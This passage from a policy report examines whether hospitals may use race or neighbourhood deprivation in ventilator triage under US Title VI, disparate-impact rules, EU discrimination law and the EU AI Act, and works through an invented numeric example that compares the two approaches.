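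Opponents of the guidance, including the conservative legal group America First Legal and Cornell law professor William Jacobson, sued New York. In another case, *Roberts v. Bassett*, federal courts dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had not shown that the guidance injured them, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The courts therefore never decided whether the guidance was lawful. The family of a patient who died after a hospital used race to refuse a ventilator could show an injury much more easily.

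No known court decision covers a racial tie-breaker in triage, a running count of allocations by race, or a learned policy that uses either. A hospital might argue that the counts contain no information about any individual, but that argument looks weak because the system can act on the counts only if it also knows each waiting patient's race.

### When a neutral rule has unequal results

A rule has a disparate impact when it never mentions race but still leaves one racial group worse off. A triage protocol based on SOFA may do this. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI barred some disparate impacts even when nobody intended them, though private citizens have not been able to sue under those regulations since 2001.

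The US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability. According to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*, an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. On 10 December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations but kept the ban on intentional discrimination. The Department of Transportation has since made the same change to its regulations. Hospitals get most of their federal money through the health department, which has separate Title VI regulations, so these two changes do not settle whether hospitals can still be liable for disparate impact.

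A hospital that unintentionally discriminates by using a biased triage score now faces less federal pressure to fix it, and using patients' race to correct the results risks a claim of intentional discrimination. A cautious hospital lawyer would therefore probably advise against including counts of past allocations by group in the system, even if they made access more equal without causing more deaths.

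### What the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. A system for allocating ventilators in a crisis would very likely qualify, although someone could argue that the entry covers triage only as far as the emergency department, since it also covers emergency calls and ambulance dispatch. The Act allows high-risk systems but requires risk management, checks for bias in the data, record-keeping and human oversight.

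These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which can include medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

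Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could make it easier to measure allocation rates by ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive data. But permission to use ethnicity to detect bias does not extend to choosing patients. Some countries, including France, also restrict the collection of data on race, so a hospital there might not have the data to calculate these rates.

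Discrimination law determines whether a hospital may favour a group that has fallen behind. An EU directive from 2000 bans racial discrimination in health care but lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race. The EU's Court of Justice has developed limits on such measures mainly in cases about women in public employment. It has accepted preferring a woman to an equally qualified man if the employer still considers each candidate's circumstances, and rejected preferring a less qualified woman. The court has not ruled on triage, but if it took the same approach there, a tie-breaker with some human judgement might survive and a preference that overrode medical priority would not.

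### Counting neighbourhoods instead

A hospital could keep *n* and *m* for richer and poorer neighbourhoods instead of classifying patients by race. The Area Deprivation Index ranks American neighbourhoods by measures such as income, education and housing. Steuwer and Eyal describe it as a second-best substitute for the Social Vulnerability Index, which includes the share of racial minorities in an area. A patient's address is usually on file even if the patient is unconscious. Persad (2021), in *Allocating Medicine Fairly in an Unfair Pandemic*, also suggests giving priority to people in hard-hit occupations, but a hospital is less likely to know a patient's job.

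Counting by neighbourhood instead of race would help only some of the same patients. Suppose 100 Black and 300 White patients need a ventilator, and the hospital treats 60% of the Black patients and 80% of the White patients. Half of the Black patients and 15% of the White patients live in deprived areas, and within each race, the hospital treats patients from both kinds of area at the same rate. Then 69.5% of patients from deprived areas get a ventilator, compared with 76.7% of patients from elsewhere, so the gap by area is about 7 points, while the gap by race is 20.

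To equalise the rates by area, the hospital has to move about five ventilators to patients from deprived areas. If it ignores race when doing this, some go to White patients, and a few would otherwise have gone to Black patients from other areas.

| Counts the hospital equalises | Black patients treated | White patients treated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| By area | 63% | 79% | 16 points |
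| By race | 75% | 75% | 0 |

These shares are invented, and more segregated cities would do better, but the problem is general. Sawicki (2021) reports in *Using Public Health Law to Minimize the Racially Disparate Impact of COVID-19* that Persad accepts that such substitutes reduce racial disparities less than explicit racial priority would. He prefers them because racial priority is too vulnerable in court. Someone who cares about poverty as well as race might see the help for poor White patients as an advantage.

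How well area deprivation substitutes for race depends on what caused the gap. If poor patients reach hospital sicker because they had worse care for years, deprivation captures part of the cause. But if SOFA misstates Black patients' kidney function, it does so in rich neighbourhoods too. Counting by area would then miss many of the people harmed and favour White patients in deprived areas whose scores were accurate.

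Neighbourhood priority has other attractions. Steuwer and Eyal report that in American surveys from spring 2021, vaccine priority by postcode had much wider support than priority by race, including among people who were otherwise sceptical. They also argue that a court might not consider it a racial classification, because everyone in the same area gets the same treatment.

Some legal risk remains. In guidance issued in July 2025, the Attorney General warned recipients of federal money against using neutral criteria as stand-ins for race. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes a tension between that guidance, which recommended evaluating the racial impact of neutral criteria, and the December rule, which removed liability for such impacts. Courts have been more tolerant so far. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy,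 although opponents said its purpose was to change the school's racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. A hospital would be safer if it adopted neighbourhood priority to help people from poor areas and could show that this was the real reason.

Other measures act before the triage decision. In *Counterpoint*, Hick and Hanfling (2022) oppose using social disadvantage to allocate critical care and instead favour identifying communities at risk and intervening there to reduce the harm. Zohny and colleagues suggest ensuring that hospitals serving disadvantaged groups have as many ventilators and trained staff as other hospitals. Moving ten ventilators to an overstretched hospital before a wave arrives does not require classifying any patient by race, and it could help people who would otherwise never enter a triage system because their hospital had no ventilator to allocate.
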